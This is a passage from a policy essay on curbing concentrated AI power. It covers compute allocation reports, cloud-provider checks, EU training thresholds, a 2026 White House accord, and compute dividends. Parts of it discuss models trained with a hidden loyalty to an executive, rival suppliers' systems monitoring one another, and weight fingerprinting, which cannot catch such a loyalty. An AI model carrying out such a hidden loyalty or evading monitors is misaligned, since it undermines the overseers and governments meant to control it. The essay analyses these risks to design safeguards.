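The rule would need more detail to work. A developer could offer its best model at a million dollars per answer, or reserve so few chips for it that customers waited for months. Legislators would therefore have to regulate price and capacity as well as access. They would also have to decide when a new version counts as "used", since developers constantly train and test new ones. Even a 30-day grace period could give a developer a valuable lead if AI were speeding up research.

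Cotra's rule also conflicts with restricted release, because it would have forced Anthropic to either sell Claude Mythos to potential attackers or stop using it. Forethought proposes varying access by capability. Developers would share hacking tools first with the people who secure critical systems, and AI research tools with employees and auditors. Most people could use tools for planning and strategy, while several government bodies would oversee military tools.

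Forethought also recommends that governments develop military AI using systems from several independent projects. If one developer had given its systems a hidden loyalty, systems from the others could monitor them. The Pentagon took a step toward this in July 2025, when it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though buying from four companies doesn't ensure that their systems will monitor one another.

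Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of an army's robots, and one supplier's robots obey its chief executive. Some past coups have needed only a few battalions, far less than a third of an army. The other robots would protect the government only if their suppliers had trained them in advance to step in. That protection would also disappear if one developer got so far ahead that no other supplier's systems could understand what its systems were doing.

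### Reports, cloud checks and thresholds

Another group of proposals would make the use of chips visible without redistributing them. Forethought wants AI projects to disclose who uses their systems, for what, and with how much compute. Trusted outsiders would get full information on sensitive uses such as AI research, and the public would get a redacted version. Information too dangerous to publish would go to a group that includes government officials, legislators from all major parties, and many of the project's employees.

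A useful monthly report might list every project that used more than 1% of a developer's chip-hours and the person who approved it. Illinois requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are different from a record of who used the chips. The project labels would be the weak point, because a developer could call almost anything "research" and an executive planning to seize power wouldn't disclose that purpose.

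Cloud companies could check part of such a report. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these companies keep records of their largest customers, verify what those customers are doing and cut off those that break the rules. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which can reveal a large training run without anyone reading the customer's data. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind it a year later.

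This check needs a cloud company that is separate from the developer. Google, Meta and SpaceX own data centres, so they would be checking their own AI labs. Epoch AI estimates that those labs had 52% of the compute available to the five best-supplied developers. Even an independent provider has a reason to be lenient with a customer that pays it billions of dollars a year.

Thresholds for training compute are already law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue, compared with Illinois's maximum of $3 million per violation.

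Regulators learn little from a training threshold about how developers use their compute. At 25% utilisation, the half of OpenAI's chips that did research and training in 2025 could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 13 hours. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion matters if the greatest danger comes from models that never go on sale.

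### AI that obeys the law

Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Forethought recommends a similar requirement, to be written into contracts with governments and into each developer's model spec, a document that describes how its AI should behave. Both proposals address the concern that checks on power weaken once leaders no longer need human cooperation. Replacing officials with AI is less dangerous if the AI refuses illegal orders as a conscientious official would.

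Some actions that could lead to a coup, such as lobbying, are legal. Forethought notes that training a hidden loyalty into a model might also be legal, so developers would have to prohibit it separately. Finding a flaw in an army's software looks much the same whether the purpose is to repair it or exploit it, and a model given only one small task may not have enough information to distinguish the two. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and review patterns of use over many sessions.

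Someone also has to make sure that the law-abiding model is the one running. Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's parameters after training, store it in several places and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Any change to the parameters would alter the fingerprint. This comparison can't detect a loyalty that the model already had when training ended, so Forethought also proposes that different teams control different stages of development and that several people review the code.

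Cotra says both her rules need a third party to verify compliance. The rules are aimed at companies, but a commenter on her essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the developers and decide for itself what their models should obey.

### The White House accord

The American government's main response so far is the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The single page asks each company for four things:

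- controls on its models, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats, and access to computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee to oversee the rest

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

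The accord's dates let people check whether a company has kept its promises, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could pass six different audits. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of making them law. An interagency task force on AI's risks and opportunities should report around the start of February, according to the 120-day schedule in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

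None of the four layers concerns how a company divides its compute or who inside it may use the best model. The largest companies that rent out compute also didn't sign the accord, so it doesn't require them to check what their customers do. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the ceremony but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Oracle isn't among the signatories either. These three companies own roughly 36% of the world's AI compute.

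### Sharing the income

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate. Today each share would be worth little. If all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were rented out at $2 an hour and the income were divided among eight billion people, each would get about $44 a year, before the cost of chips and electricity. If the income from the 71% that the five hyperscalers own were divided among Americans only, each would get about $730. These sums could become large if compute kept growing and AI labour kept its price, but they also depend heavily on who counts as a recipient.

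A compute dividend would be no more secure than the one Alaska has paid its residents from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut that yearly payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy* proposes giving bargaining power to the people whose writing, research and other data go into AI. One newspaper's refusal to license its articles barely affects a model, but a joint refusal by all newspapers might have a noticeable effect. Groups of producers would therefore appoint trusted organisations to negotiate with AI companies about payment, reporting and what the companies may do with the resulting models. Negotiating over how models are used is unusual because it would give people outside the industry a say in what developers do with AI.

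Competitors who agree on prices may break competition law, so the proposal asks governments to create safe harbours for such groups. It also needs better ways to measure how much particular data improves a model. Its weakness as a response to AGI is that the groups' bargaining power is probably greatest now. Developers have already trained on much of what people have written, and AI that generates and checks its own data needs less data from people.

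### Sharing the votes

Nick Bostrom proposed an open global investment model in 2025, in which one or more companies would develop AGI and people and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. The host government would set the companies' legal duties. The model requires no treaty, and much of it exists already, since investors in many countries can buy shares in Google, Meta and Nvidia. Foreigners with a stake in the leading company would also have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

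Shareholders can have a claim on a company's profits but very little control over it. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds most of the votes in Meta with well under a fifth of its shares, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. People with no savings would own no shares unless a government bought some for them. If the host country's government seized the company, foreign shareholders would depend on that country's courts.

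In a multinational project, governments would hold the votes. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested modelling one on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with about 61%. Intelsat had a satellite in orbit within a year. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, each member state has one vote, which is fairer to small countries but might not attract the country with the most chips. CERN's budget is around $1.5 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

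A leading country will share control only if it gains something from doing so. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation in 1946, when the United States no longer needed British help. The Netherlands and Taiwan have a stronger position in AI while American developers depend on their chip-making machines and factories, but they would have to negotiate before that dependence ended.

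### A developer that keeps 60% for itself

A developer with the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could comply with every current law, hire its auditor on time and publish its evaluations. If it had been selling 90% of its inference compute to customers, it could still legally start keeping 60% for internal research without announcing the change.

On the brain-based estimate, 156,000 AI workers now work for the developer and 104,000 for its customers. If the developer could sell its internal labour at $50 an hour, it is giving up about $68 billion a year. Its research compute, including the chips it already used for experiments and training, has grown about 1.5-fold, so its research could be up to 1.5 times as fast even if compute tightly limits progress. The internal work might produce medicines, but it might also produce a lasting lead over everyone else or a plan to take over a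 government.

| Proposal | Would it reveal the 60%? | Would it limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | No | Hardly |
| Separating clouds from developers | No, but it adds an independent record keeper | Only for developers that own data centres |
| Limit on total compute | No, the total hasn't changed | No |
| Limit on compute for own use | Only with reporting | Yes, if enforced |
| Selling internal models | It reveals the model but not the share | Partly; the developer still runs more copies |
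| Several government suppliers | No | It limits what a hidden loyalty could do |
| Allocation reports | Yes, if honest | Only if someone can act on them |
| Checks by cloud providers | Perhaps, from network traffic | They can cut off chips if the law says when |
| Training thresholds | No | No |
| AI that obeys the law | No | It blocks illegal steps, but the research is legal |
| White House accord | Only if an auditor happens to ask | No |
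| Dividends or wider shareholding | No | Hardly |

Allocation reports are the only proposal designed to reveal the change. They would have to be more frequent than the quarterly summaries that Illinois requires.

To prevent harm, a law might require outside approval before a developer keeps more than a quarter of its inference compute for its own use, with exceptions for work such as medical research. Reviewers would have to examine the computing jobs themselves, because the same number of chips could be used to design a vaccine or a drone army. Evaluators embedded at the developer could do this if they had access to its logs, but developers currently decide what such evaluators see. If the reviewers found something alarming, a regulator would need the power to stop the job within days, and the cloud company could carry out the order.

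If the state funded dividends with a tax on AI revenue, it could encourage a developer to move compute from customers to internal research, because doing so would reduce the developer's tax bill. A tax on each chip would avoid this, since the developer would owe the same amount however it used the chip.

### Where the proposals conflict

Separating frontier labs from the companies that own their compute would complement cloud checks. If Google, Meta and SpaceX had to rent compute for their frontier labs from independent companies, those companies could keep records on the half of the five developers' compute that no outsider now observes.

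Selling internal models is harder to combine with safety. Cotra says that keeping several companies at the same level tightens the race and leaves developers less time to work on keeping AI under control. Her own rule on selling internal models could have a similar effect, because trailing companies could learn from the leader's best model as soon as the leader used it.

Payments for data would help writers and researchers but add to the fixed cost of developing a model. OpenAI could afford these payments more easily than a start-up could, so bargaining over data might leave fewer developers unless small ones paid less. Competition between sellers of AI labour would leave little profit to distribute as dividends. A monopoly would pay a bigger dividend, and the millions of people who lived on it might then vote against breaking up the monopoly.

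Rules that restrain companies can also strengthen whoever runs the government. An honest regulator could use a detailed monthly account of every developer's compute to work out where to look for a plot, but a president with bad intentions could use it to decide which chips to seize first. The reports would be harder to misuse if they also went to the legislature and opposition parties. Requiring a court's approval before anyone cuts off a developer's compute would help too, though it would slow the response to a real emergency.
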